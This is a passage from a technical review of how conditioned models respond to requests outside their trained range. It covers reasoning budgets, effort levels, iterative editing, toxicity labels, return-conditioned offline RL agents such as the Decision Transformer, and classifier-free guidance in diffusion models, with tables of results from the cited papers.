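| All four, then mixed | 79.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

After reinforcement learning at 6,000 tokens alone, the model kept to a budget of 2,000 less than half the time, and training on 2,000 itself brought the largest improvement. The 97.2% compliance at 10,000 tokens is weak evidence of extrapolation because the fine-tuning data had already covered budgets of that size, and a model can easily stay under a high limit while ignoring it. *TimeStampEval* (2025) reports, for instance, that Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 600 to 850 thinking tokens on one search task whether its limit was 1,000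 or 20,000.

A budget can also shape a model without appearing in the prompt. Developers usually cut off answers at a fixed length during reinforcement learning to save money, and truncated answers earn no reward. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B this way with a cap of about 4,000 tokens, then allowed it 64,000 on hard competition problems. It used 5,000 on average, down from 27,300 before the training. At the 4,000-token limit its accuracy was 34.8 percentage points higher than the original model's, but at 64,000 it was 30.2 points lower.

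When Zavidnyi and colleagues deleted the model's final answer, added the word "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens, but its reduced accuracy on these problems did not change. With a training cap of 8,000 tokens, training on easy problems, which seldom reach the cap, lowered accuracy at the 64,000-token limit by only 6.8 points, while training on hard ones lowered it by 22.3. A developer who tests only at the training cap would see a large gain and miss the loss at the higher limit.

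Other models take an effort setting instead of a number of tokens. In *e1*, Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) trained models on prompts such as "Let's spend 60% effort", with values from 20% to 100%. At the start of training, the percentage did not affect answer length. The models learned its meaning from a reward that allowed longer answers at higher percentages, relative to the usual length of a correct answer to the same problem. After a calibration step, relative length was within about 11% of the request on average. They tested only the range they trained on, so how the models would respond to requests for 5% or 150% effort remains an open question.

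Even when output length follows the setting, answer quality may not. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that in tests of coding agents, higher effort always produced more output, but the success rate had plateaus and dips. On eight benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, output and success rate both rose smoothly. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) adds that a higher level can fail on tasks that a lower level solved. This happened even in a comparison where the higher level solved 16 more tasks overall. If more effort sometimes hurts within the trained range, a level beyond it is an unreliable way to get better answers, even if it produces longer ones.

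### Reaching a new value by small edits

For qualities that a model can't count, another approach is to avoid naming the new value at all. A person can make a lukewarm review slightly warmer without knowing what a perfect review looks like, and can then do it again. Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea in *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*. For sentiment, they used only Yelp reviews with two to four stars and proceeded as follows:

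1. Train a scorer on these reviews to predict the number of stars.
2. Blank out a few words of a review and have a language model fill the gap, which gives a slightly different review.
3. Score both versions and keep the pair if they differ by less than 0.4 stars.
4. Train an editor on the pairs, in both directions, with a tag that says whether the score should go up or down.
5. Apply the editor to a new review ten times in a row. Optionally, generate five versions at each step and keep the one that the scorer rates best.

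The control variable in this method is a direction, and both directions occur throughout the training data. Only the starting text moves out of range, and it does so gradually.

The table shows how often each method pushed a review past a target. A second classifier, trained on all five ratings, judged the results.

| Method | Targets of 2.5 and 3.5 stars | Targets of 1.5 and 4.5 stars |
|---|---|---|
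| Target score written into the input | 77.3% | 21.5% |
| Repeated random edits, best of five | 66.3% | 32.4% |
| Genhance, an earlier method, best of 50 | 90.8% | 38.7% |
| Repeated trained edits, no scorer | 94.7% | 37.6% |
| Repeated trained edits, best of five | 92.1% | 61.0% |

Repeated trained edits with the scorer worked nearly three times as often as asking for the score directly. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model given the direct request trained on the same small edits but had to make a large one in a single step. Part of the advantage also comes from the number of attempts, since Genhance reached 55.0% when it could pick from 100 versions instead of 50. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that the repeated edits may also alter the facts in a review, not just its sentiment.

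They also applied the method to two proteins. The first task was to find more stable variants of a human protein, ACE2. The stability score is 0 for the natural protein and lower for more stable ones, and the training data went down to −4. The variants were evaluated with FoldX, a program that estimates a protein's stability from its structure. Of 10,000 variants made with the scorer's help, 36.1% scored below −5, 9.8% below −6 and 1.9% below −7. The method can thus produce variants outside the trained range, but they become several times rarer with each further point.

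The second task concerned a virus shell used in gene therapy. The training data contained only variants less fit than the natural one, which scores 0. The method found fitter variants 22.3% of the time, compared with 6.4% for random edits with the same scorer, but only 0.2% scored above 2.

The scorer has the same problem as the generator because it also learned only from the trained range. In the ACE2 task, its average score for the edited proteins levelled off at about −3.6 after seven rounds, but FoldX gave the final variants an average of −4.66, so the scorer's values no longer reflected the real improvement near the edge of its training data. On the virus shell, its predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the true values in the training data but only 0.34 in the fitter range.

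A scorer like this can still help while the search is inside its training range. It raised the share of ACE2 variants below −5 from 6.2% to 36.1%, and most of the route from 0 to −5 lay inside that range. For the virus shell, where the search began at the edge of the range, it raised the share of improved variants only from 18.8% to 22.3%. It is least useful for deciding when to stop, so Padmakumar and colleagues ran a fixed number of edits. Once the scores no longer match the true values, selecting on them further may only favor the scorer's mistakes.

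### "Toxicity: 0.0"

Prabhumoye and colleagues trained their MEDA models with two numerical labels, "toxicity: 0.1" and "toxicity: 0.5". A user who wants the cleanest possible text might well type "toxicity: 0.0". The predicted result depends on how the label is encoded. Suppose a model writes toxic text 2% of the time under the label 0.1 and 50% under 0.5.

If each label had its own learned vector, the one for 0.0 would be untrained and the output could be anything, including text more toxic than under 0.5. The closest test of this prediction comes from Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick, who got five-star reviews when they requested one star, which shows that the output can be the opposite of what was requested.

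If the label is given as a raw number, the model might continue a trend. If the log-odds of toxic text rose in a straight line with the label, the rate at 0.0 would be about 0.8%. But many other curves fit two labels equally well. The network may have learned a switch, producing clean text for anything below about 0.3, and the rate at 0.0 would then still be 2%, which is also safe. The sentiment experiments give only moderate support for a trend. After training on four ratings, the copied number produced one-star reviews about 35% of the time, and here there are only two labels.

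A sinusoidal code would behave much like a raw number in this case, because even its fastest wave doesn't begin to repeat between 0 and 0.5, and the sine of a small number is almost equal to the number. If the developer stored the scores as 0, 10 and 50 instead, the fast waves would no longer follow the order of the labels, and the prediction would be much less certain.

MEDA's labels are text, which is the hardest case to predict. The model's other training text contains plenty of numbers, so it may have learned that 0.0 is less than 0.1, but it didn't need to know this to use its toxicity labels. It could have treated the two labels as arbitrary names. If it then relies only on the part that both labels share, "toxicity: 0.", it should behave like a mixture of the two. The clean label was about 4.7 times as common as the toxic one in that training run, so the mixture would be 82% clean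 mode and 18% toxic mode. With the illustrative rates, the model would write toxic text about 10% of the time, five times as often as under the label 0.1.

The closest test comes from Padmakumar and colleagues, whose model received its target score as text. Its success rate fell from 77.3% to 21.5% outside the trained range, even though it had trained on many different scores between 2 and 4 and so had much more evidence of their order. However, a review that missed a target of 4.5 stars could still be very positive. The result shows that writing the target as text is an unreliable way to get beyond the trained range, but it doesn't show whether the output would be worse than with the last trained label.

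A developer can avoid out-of-range requests by using finer labels. MEDA's clean samples all shared one label, but with separate labels for 0.02 and 0.05, a request for very clean text would lie inside the trained range. If the model is already trained, the software can replace "0.0" with "0.1" before the request reaches the network.

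## Asking an agent for a higher return than it has seen

For an agent trained on logged games or robot runs, the control variable is the target return. The developer hopes for better results than any run in the log, so the obvious request is a return higher than the best in the data. Requests outside the trained range may therefore be the main use of such an agent, whereas with a text generator they are usually accidents or experiments.

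### A target that counts down

In most reinforcement learning, an agent acts and sees which rewards follow. In offline reinforcement learning, the developer has only a fixed log of past behaviour. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the developer cannot change the decisions that produced this log. The method suits fields such as medicine, where trying out actions can be expensive or dangerous.

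Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned this problem into conditional training. They labelled every step of every logged run with the total reward that the run went on to collect from there. A transformer then learned to predict each action from the recent labels, states and actions. At test time, the agent works in a loop:

1. The user sets a target return, and the model receives it with the starting state.
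2. The agent takes the action that the model predicts.
3. The software subtracts the reward received from the target.
4. The model receives the new target and the new state, and the loop repeats until the run ends.

The target return enters the model through a linear layer, the encoding that extrapolated best for sentence length. Each reward is subtracted from the target, so if the target is 90 and the first action earns 10, the model next receives 80. This resembles the countdown of words left to write, but it does less to bring an unfamiliar request back into range. Suppose the best logged run scored 100 in total and still had 60 to collect at its midpoint. An agent that does equally well with a target of 120 reaches the midpoint with 80 to go. The training data includes targets of 80, but only at earlier points in a run, so the combination of target and state is new.

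Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range and plotted it against the average return achieved. The two were highly correlated on every task, and almost identical on the Atari game Pong and two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, another Atari game, asking for a higher return than the best episode in the data still improved performance, so the model can sometimes extrapolate. However, it scored only 2.5 on Seaquest, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100. The logged episodes were presumably poor too, which left a lot of room to improve on the best of them.

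A high target can also work well without extrapolation. In the Key-to-Door task, an agent must pick up a key in the first room and reach a door in the third. Random actions succeed 3.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues trained the Decision Transformer on 10,000 random runs, and it succeeded 94.6% of the time when asked for a success. At the random rate, about 300 of the training runs had presumably succeeded, and a model that copied only those did as well, at 95.1%. On a set of robot tasks, the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1 and a model that copied the best tenth of the data averaged 56.7. In these cases, a high target seems mostly to pick out the best part of the log. On Atari, where the log was small, copying the best tenth did much worse than the Decision Transformer, which could also learn from the rest.

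### How two networks respond to extreme targets

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler method that Emmons and colleagues introduced in 2021. RvS uses a plain feed-forward network whose only inputs are the current state and the remaining target return divided by the number of steps left.

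They trained both methods on three logs of the Walker robot. The "medium" log comes from a policy about a third as good as an expert. The "medium-expert" log adds an equal amount of expert behaviour to the medium log. The "medium-replay" log contains an agent's experience while it was learning to reach the medium level, so most of its runs have low returns.

On the medium-replay log, RvS's return rose with the target, peaked near the best return in the data, and then fell sharply at higher targets. This sharp fall did not occur on the other two logs. The Decision Transformer's return stayed level at high targets on all three logs.

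Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how the target enters the network. The Decision Transformer takes the target and the state as separate tokens, and its attention layers set how much each token contributes, so it can give an unfamiliar target almost no weight. RvS takes the target and the state together as one input and cannot easily reduce the target's influence.

To test this, they joined the target and the state into a single token at each step of the transformer. Averaged over ten training runs, the modified model's return depended strongly on the target and dropped quickly once the target was outside the range of the data. This suggests that the original model's return stays level because the model ignores extreme targets, not because it has learned what they mean.

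### Training on inflated targets

Nguyen and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first makes good runs more common in training. The software sorts the logged runs into 20 bins by return and draws from each bin with a probability proportional to

f / (f + 0.01) · exp(−d / κ)

where f is the bin's share of the runs, d is the distance from its average return to the best return in the log, and κ is the distance from the 90th percentile to the best return. The exponential favours bins near the top. The first factor stops a nearly empty bin from dominating: it is 0.95 for a bin with 20% of the runs, 0.5 for one with 1%, and 0.09 for one with 0.1%.

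The second remedy trains the network on inflated targets. For runs in the top 5%, the software raises the target by a random amount, to at least the best return in the log. The network must still predict the actions that the run took. If the best run scored 100, a run that scored 95 might also appear with a target of 130. The network then learns to respond to a request for 130 with the behaviour that earned 95.

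This closes the gap in ordinary training because the loss now covers high targets too, but only up to a limit. In the robot experiments, the targets went up to about 3,460 points above the log's best return. The choice of which runs to inflate also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues inflated the targets of half or all of the runs, results on the medium-replay log were poor because the network learned to respond to high targets with mediocre actions.

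Both methods were tested on nine robot logs, always with an expert's return as the target. Scores are scaled so that an expert gets 100.

| Log | RvS | RvS with remedies | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
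| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| Average of all nine logs | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

The average score rose by 18% for RvS and 8% for the Decision Transformer. Nearly two thirds of the gain for RvS comes from the two HalfCheetah logs in the table, where it had failed almost completely. On the medium HalfCheetah log, reweighting alone lowered the score from 16.2 to 4.0, while inflated targets alone raised it to 40.7. Inflated targets address a fault that the Decision Transformer doesn't have, so that model's smaller gain probably comes from the reweighting.

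The table also shows that the fall in performance is hard to predict. RvS handled high targets well on Walker's medium log and badly on HalfCheetah's, and it scored 87.7 on Hopper's medium-replay log, where a developer might have expected trouble. Its best target also differed between logs, so capping requests at the best logged return would not always give the best result.

Agents trained on inflated targets can still beat their data. On the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, Nguyen and colleagues asked for five times the best return in the log. On a scale where a professional gamer gets 100, RvS scored −0.4 on Qbert and 0.2 on Seaquest. With both remedies it scored 19.1 and 1.4, and in both games its returns were much higher than that of the best logged episode. One possible reason is that a network that imitates many good episodes at once doesn't reproduce the mistakes peculiar to each, so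 it could beat them all without learning what a fivefold target means.

### When ignoring the target is the fault

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) treat the same insensitivity as a defect because they want a single agent that can play at any requested level, for example as a video game opponent for both beginners and experts. An agent that plays equally well regardless of the target can't do this.

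A Decision Transformer trained on a medium-replay log of Ant, a four-legged robot, collected far more reward than the user had asked for, whatever the target. The remaining target fell well below zero, but the agent's behaviour did not visibly change. The first attention layer gave most of its weight to the states and very little to the targets. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' explanation, although here the model neglected ordinary targets as well as extreme ones.

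Attention weights add up to one, so in the original design any weight on states and actions leaves less for the targets. Tanaka and colleagues added a separate attention layer that covers only the targets, so all of its weight goes to them. A second component rescales each state and action according to the target at the same step.

For each log, they chose seven equally spaced targets from the 5th to the 95th percentile of returns and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. They then measured the average distance between target and achieved return. An agent that ignored the target and always scored 50 would average an error of 28.6, so an error near or above 28.6 means the target has little useful effect.

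| Log | Decision Transformer | Return-aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium-replay | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 12.2 | 4.4 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| Ant, medium | 37.3 | 26.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Average of 12 robot logs | 19.5 | 10.8 |

These results help reconcile the 2021 plot with the complaint about insensitivity. The plot used medium-replay logs for its robots, and on those logs the original model follows targets fairly well for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but hardly at all for Ant. On two medium logs it does worse than an agent that always scores 50. A medium log comes from a single policy, so its runs probably have similar returns and the model can learn little from them about how to act for different targets. Stretching a narrow range of returns to a 100-point scale also magnifies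 the errors. The new design cut the average error by 45% on the robots and by about two thirds on four Atari games, but it made almost no difference on HalfCheetah's medium log.

A network that can ignore the target still works when the request is absurd but gives the user little control, whereas one that has to use the target can fail when the user enters a bad value, as the version with joined tokens showed. Tanaka and colleagues kept all their targets inside the range of the data, so their results don't show whether their model would also fail at extreme ones, though its design gives some reason to expect that it would. When the aim was to do as well as possible on the robot logs, their model got higher returns than the Decision Transformer, so relying on the target had no obvious drawback there.

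The trade-off need not be strict, because a developer can want a model to follow the requested return inside the trained range and remain stable above it. Inflated targets are one way to get both, since they stabilize the response to very high requests and leave behavior in most of the range unchanged. Training the return-aligned network on inflated targets would directly test whether it can do both.

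If the agent's return levels off, a user who just wants the highest possible return loses little. But a user who relies on the agent to reach a stated target has to compare that target with the return achieved, because there is no other sign that the agent fell short. Rewards are easier to measure than toxicity, but measuring them means running the agent, and developers often choose offline learning because they can't safely do that.

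### Good halves in different runs

An agent can fail to reach an unseen target return even when the log contains every action it needs. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two steps. At each step the agent chooses between an action that earns 0 and one that earns 1. The log contains two runs, one that earns 0 and then 1, and one that earns 1 and then 0. Both total 1, but the best possible total is 2.

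At the first step, the training data pairs a target of 1 with each action equally often, so the model learns to choose between them at random. No example has a target of 2. Zhou and colleagues assume that a model responds to an unseen target with a mixture of its responses to logged examples in the same state. If so, the model asked for 2 still gives half its probability to the action that earns nothing, and adding more copies of the same two runs doesn't change this.

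Real networks may not follow this assumption. In the second step of the log, a target of 1 goes with the rewarding action and a target of 0 with the other one. A network might generalize that pattern to the first step, take the rewarding action when given a higher target, and earn a return of 2, though nothing in the first-step data supports this generalization.

Another result in the same paper doesn't need the assumption. It concerns agents that see only the current state and the target. Here is a two-round version of it, with a left and a right button:

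- In game A, right pays 1 in the first round and left pays 1 in the second. The log has one run that always presses left and one that always presses right.
- In game B, left pays 1 in both rounds. The log has one run that presses left and then right, and one that presses right and then left.

The logs from games A and B give identical training examples. In the first round, a target of 1 appears once with left and once with right. In the second round, a target of 1 appears with left and a target of 0 with right. When the user asks for 2, the correct first move is right in game A and left in game B, so no training method can get both games right from these examples.

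Stitching means combining the good part of one run with the good part of another. Zhou and colleagues tested it in a maze. Half of the logged runs reached the goal by a detour, and the other half took the direct route but stopped partway. The best logged run scored 71.8, but a Decision Transformer given this score as its target averaged only 57.2. In a separate log that included runs along the full direct route, the best score was 137.9.

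To fix this, they simulate the missing runs using two models, one trained to predict how the maze responds to actions and the other to imitate the logged behaviour. They keep only the runs whose predicted return beats the best in the log and train a return-conditioned agent on those. This agent averaged 91.5 in the real maze. A Decision Transformer trained on the same simulated runs averaged 79.8, so most of the improvement came from the data. Like the repeated small edits to reviews, this method avoids asking a model for a value missing from its training data.

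The new method also worked on three robot-arm tasks where the log contained the two halves of each job, such as opening a drawer and taking out an object, only in separate runs. It succeeded 48% to 68% of the time, while the Decision Transformer never completed any of the tasks. However, the new method depends heavily on the simulation. With a simpler model of the environment, its success rate on one task fell from 48% to zero.

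### Mistaking luck for skill

High targets can mislead an agent even when they are well inside the range of the data. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 10 or a gamble that returns 100 with 5% probability and nothing otherwise, which averages 5. The agent recorded in the data chose each option half the time.

By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained return-conditioned model chooses an action with probability

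p(action | state, target) = p(action | state) · p(target | state, action) / p(target | state)

For a target of 100, the sure option contributes 0.5 · 0 = 0 and the gamble contributes 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.025. The agent therefore always gambles and earns 5 on average. With a target of 10, it always takes the sure reward, which doubles its average return to 10. More data would not help, because every logged run with a return of 100 did come from the gamble.

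If the game lasts several rounds, the countdown makes the agent chase its losses. Suppose there are ten rounds and the target is 100, the total of ten sure rewards. If the agent gambles in the first round and loses, it still needs 100 from nine rounds, but nine sure rewards total only 90. The only logged runs that returned 100 over nine rounds won one gamble and lost eight. The agent therefore gambles in every remaining round and averages about 45, when taking the sure rewards would have guaranteed 90.

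*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example and another in which no target return makes the model always pick the best action. In the second, a run can only win or lose. The good action wins 90% of the time, but the logged agent chose it only 10% of the time. The agent otherwise chose the bad action, which wins 10% of the time. Each action therefore accounts for half of the logged wins (0.1 · 0.9 = 0.9 · 0.1). A model conditioned on winning picks each action half of the time and wins 50% of its runs, compared with 90% for an agent that always picks the good action.

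They also prove when return-conditioned agents do reach their targets. The result uses three conditions:

- Coverage: at least a share α of the logged runs from each starting state achieved exactly the target return.
- Near-determinism: the chance that an action has something other than its usual result is at most ε.
- Consistency: the target falls by the reward received at each step, which the Decision Transformer's loop guarantees.

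For runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the target by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 5%, the shortfall is at most 2.2 out of a possible return of 10. If only 0.1% of the runs achieved the target, the limit is about 100, which is uninformative because the return cannot exceed 10. If actions always have the same result, ε is zero and the agent reaches any target that the log covers. If the target is above every return in the log, α is zero and the guarantee does not apply, even in a fully deterministic world. The theorem assumes a perfectly trained model, so a real one can do worse than the formula, though it may still do well without the guarantee if it happens to generalise.

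Coverage is hard to get in long tasks because a high return may require many good actions in a row. In a deterministic example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the returns that would reveal the better first move appear in at most one run in ten billion when the task has 20 steps.

They saw a milder version of this problem in a simulation where an agent had to reach a goal surrounded by a penalty zone. The logged behaviour was a random walk, and runs that reached the goal usually spent longer in the penalty zone, so very few had a positive return. Neither RvS nor the Decision Transformer learned to earn a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, both did well.

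### Estimating the value of an action first

Recent methods try to avoid these problems by giving the agent a second source of information. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* that a target should be both high and present in the data, and that a number fixed in advance can't fully meet both requirements. Some newer Decision Transformers therefore use a network to predict a suitable target in each state. This helps with stitching, because the target can rise when the agent reaches a state from which some other run did well.

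Predicted targets don't help the agent find better actions than those in the log. Lin and colleagues show this with a single-state task in which the action is a number a and the reward is 1 − a². The best action is 0, but the log contains only actions further than 0.5 from it, with rewards below 0.75. The Decision Transformer could not do much better than the logged actions, with or without predicted targets.

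The transformer did better with a value estimate, which comes from a separate network that predicts the return from an action. Lin and colleagues start with the action that the transformer proposes, shift it in small steps in the direction that raises the estimate, and take the version with the highest estimate. In the toy task, this finds actions that the log doesn't contain. However, the value network has to extrapolate into the gap around 0. That is easy for a smooth curve like this one, but the estimate could be wrong if the reward were more irregular.

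Lin and colleagues use the value estimate to raise the return, while Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, use one to make the return match the target. Their system, Doctor, generates actions for many targets close to the requested one, estimates the value of each action, and takes the one whose value is closest to the request. If the request is higher than every estimate, Doctor takes the action with the highest estimated value, which is the best one available if the estimates are right.

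To test high targets, Pei and colleagues removed the highest-return runs from the medium-replay logs of Hopper and Walker. Doctor's returns stayed closer to the targets than the Decision Transformer's, including when the target was near or above the best remaining return. In a separate test on three medium logs, leaving out the value check raised the average error from 12.0 to 28.6 on Walker and from 16.2 to 26.2 on HalfCheetah, but only from 10.4 to 12.9 on Hopper. Doctor's whole procedure took 0.013 seconds, only 0.003 seconds longer than the Decision Transformer, because the network processes all the candidates at once.

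Pei and colleagues also prove that the chosen action's true value differs from the target by at most the distance from the target to the nearest candidate's true value, plus twice the largest error in the value estimates. Generating more candidates can shrink the first part but not the second. The estimates come from the same log as everything else, so they are likely to be least reliable for the actions needed to reach a very high target.

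If Doctor estimated average values accurately, it would choose correctly between the earlier sure 10 and the gamble worth 5 on average. Asked for 100, it would take the sure 10, because 10 is closer to 100 than 5 is. But its training loss can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which favours actions that sometimes turned out well. With a weight of 0.7 on underestimates and 0.3 on overestimates, it would estimate the gamble's value at about 10.9 instead of 5, and the agent would gamble again.

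## Turning a condition up with guidance and steering vectors

A request for an unseen value depends on how well the network generalizes to a number it never trained on. A user can avoid this by keeping a familiar value and multiplying its effect. With the "good" tag, for example, the software can calculate the difference between the model's predictions with and without the tag, then apply three times that difference. Developers can also do this with the model's internal activations or weights. The multiplier becomes a new control with its own usable range.

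### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the best-known version for diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. During training they replaced the class label with a null token on a random share of the examples, a form of tag dropout, so that one network learned to work with and without a label. At each step of generation, the software runs the network twice and combines the results:

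guided prediction = w · (prediction with the label) + (1 − w) · (prediction without it)

The number w is the guidance strength. Ordinary conditional sampling has w = 1, and w = 0 ignores the label. At w = 3 the result is the labelled prediction plus twice the difference between the two. (Ho and Salimans use a scale that is one lower, so the strengths quoted here are one higher than theirs.)

The aim is to sample from the distribution

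p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x | c)^w · p(x)^(1−w)

By Bayes' rule, this is the same as p(x | c) · p(c | x)^(w−1). Guidance multiplies each output's ordinary conditional probability by a factor that shrinks as the label becomes less likely for that output. At w = 3, an output that would carry the label half the time loses three quarters of its weight relative to one that would always carry it.

The model in the earlier example writes toxic text 1% of the time with its clean tag and 4.6% without a tag. If the tag changes only how often toxic text appears, and not what it is like, the formula with w = 3 lowers the rate to about 1 in 2,200. But guidance also multiplies a condition's harmful effects. With the description of polite text that backfired on GPT-2, by the same arithmetic, w = 3 would raise the rate of toxic continuations from 58.4% to about 70%.

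The result also depends on what the model learned to do without the label. Ho and Salimans dropped labels at random, so their null token represented the whole dataset. In the training data for Prabhumoye and colleagues' INST models, most untagged text had middling toxicity scores and very little was highly toxic. Guidance would mostly push those models' output away from middling text, and it would suppress the most toxic text less than it would if the untagged text had been chosen at random.

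The model needs little training on the null condition. Dropping the label from 10% or 20% of training examples worked about equally well, but dropping it from 50% was consistently worse.

### A worked case with two bell curves

Suppose that some quality of the output, such as formality, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 across the whole corpus. Under the label "formal" it has mean 1 and variance 1. With w = 3, the logarithm of the guided density is, apart from a constant,

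−3 · (x − 1)²/2 + 2 · x²/4 = −x² + 3x − 3/2 = −(x − 1.5)² + 3/4

This is a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 0.5. The average output is more formal than the average text with the label, and the outputs vary less.

Guidance reduces variety at both ends of the score range. With the label alone, 2.3% of outputs score above 3, but with guidance only 1.7% do, even though the average is higher. A user who wants a single extremely formal text would do better to take many samples without guidance and keep the most formal one.

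In this example, the mean is 2w/(w + 1) and the variance is 2/(w + 1) for any strength w. The mean never passes 2, a value that 16% of ordinary labelled texts exceed, so guidance here goes past the typical labelled text without leaving the range of the training data. The limit is 2 because that is where labelled texts are most over-represented compared with the corpus as a whole. Beyond 2, the corpus is wide enough to account for extreme texts without the label.

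That limit disappears if the unconditional distribution is too narrow. With a variance of 1 instead of 2, the guided mean is w, so a strength of 10 centres the outputs nine standard deviations above the labelled average. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that real models are closer to this case, because a network usually learns a cruder picture of the data without a label than with one. They model the unconditional distribution as one bell curve and the conditional distribution as several bell curves of the same shape, all at the same distance from the unconditional curve's centre.

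In this model, guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by w, which exaggerates the features that set the cluster apart. It also concentrates the samples around the output that the sampler produces from zero noise. This concentration has an upper limit, so variety shrinks but doesn't vanish. Pfrommer and colleagues found both effects in large pretrained image models, where the concentration was also limited.

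### Real samplers don't follow the formula

In the running example, a toxicity score determines each sentence's tag. Apart from the few sentences left untagged, every sentence in the good group therefore has the good tag, so p(c | x) is 1. The formula penalizes none of these sentences and gives the same distribution at every strength. By this reasoning, guidance could not make the output cleaner than the good tag already does.

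Software that applies guidance one token at a time would still change the output. Suppose a corpus has two equally common openings. Every text with the calm opening turns out good, and half of the texts with the sharp opening do. Under the good tag, the calm opening has a probability of 2/3, and the formula for whole texts leaves it there. Guiding the first token with w = 3 gives the calm opening a weight of (2/3)³/(1/2)² and the sharp one (1/3)³/(1/2)², which raises the calm opening's probability to 89%. The guided model avoids openings that could still go wrong, even though conditioning on the tag would have kept the rest of the text good. For toxicity this errs on the safe side, but it means fewer good texts that begin sharply.

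Diffusion models behave similarly, because a half-finished image is still noisy enough that it could belong to several classes. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) studries two classes on separate stretches of a line, where the formula again changes nothing. It proves that a strongly guided sampler nevertheless produces almost all of its samples near the edge of the chosen class that is farthest from the other class.

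They also studied two overlapping bell curves with means of 1 and −1 and a variance of 1. With strong guidance towards the class with mean 1, the samples move outwards roughly in proportion to √w. Solving their equation numerically for w = 10, with zero starting noise, gives a value of about 3.5. This is about 1.85 above the formula's most likely value of about 1.65, which is itself about 0.65 above the class mean.

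The choice of sampler matters as well. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, compared two standard ones, DDPM, which adds a little fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which adds none. Without guidance they produce the same distribution. For a conditional variance of 1 and an unconditional variance of 2, as in the worked case but with both means at zero, their equations give these variances for the output:

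| Guidance strength w | Formula | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

At w = 10, DDIM's variance is about a ninetieth of what the formula gives. Bradley and Nakkiran also proved that guided DDPM is equivalent to alternating between an ordinary conditional step and a step that sharpens the distribution with a strength of 2w − 1. This matches the table, since at w = 10 the sharpening strength is 19, for which the formula gives a variance of 0.10. In real image models, the two samplers differ much less than the theory predicts, and nobody has fully explained why.

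*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same mismatch outside images, in models that generate discrete tokens by filling in blanks, at all three guidance strengths tested. So a user can predict fairly well which way guidance will shift the output, but the formula predicts the size of the shift poorly.

### How much guidance is too much

Ho and Salimans scored 50,000 images at each strength on two measures. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The Inception score rises when a classifier can recognise the images confidently, and higher is better. The columns give results for models that generate images 64 or 128 pixels wide.

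| w | FID, 64 pixels | Inception score, 64 pixels | FID, 128 pixels | Inception score, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 3 | 21.03 | 225.5 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

For the small images, FID was best at a guidance strength of 1.1 and was worse than with no guidance from 1.2 upwards. For the larger images, the corresponding strengths were 1.3 and 2. The Inception score kept rising, so a developer who measured only how well the images matched their labels would see no reason to stop increasing the guidance. Most of the damage at these strengths is lost variety, since individual images look more convincing as w increases. At w = 4, the colours also become oversaturated.

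Much stronger guidance can ruin the images. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that for any error in the network's predictions, however small, strong enough guidance will in some cases produce samples outside the training data. The guided sampler moves past the edge of the data before returning to produce the final image. The network was trained on few examples in that region, and an error there can prevent the return. Making the network more accurate helps only a little, because the guidance strength that the proof requires grows extremely slowly as the error shrinks.

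This suggests choosing the largest w at which the path doesn't swing out and come back, a rule they tried on synthetic data and on images. A developer can check the path during generation, without a classifier or human ratings.

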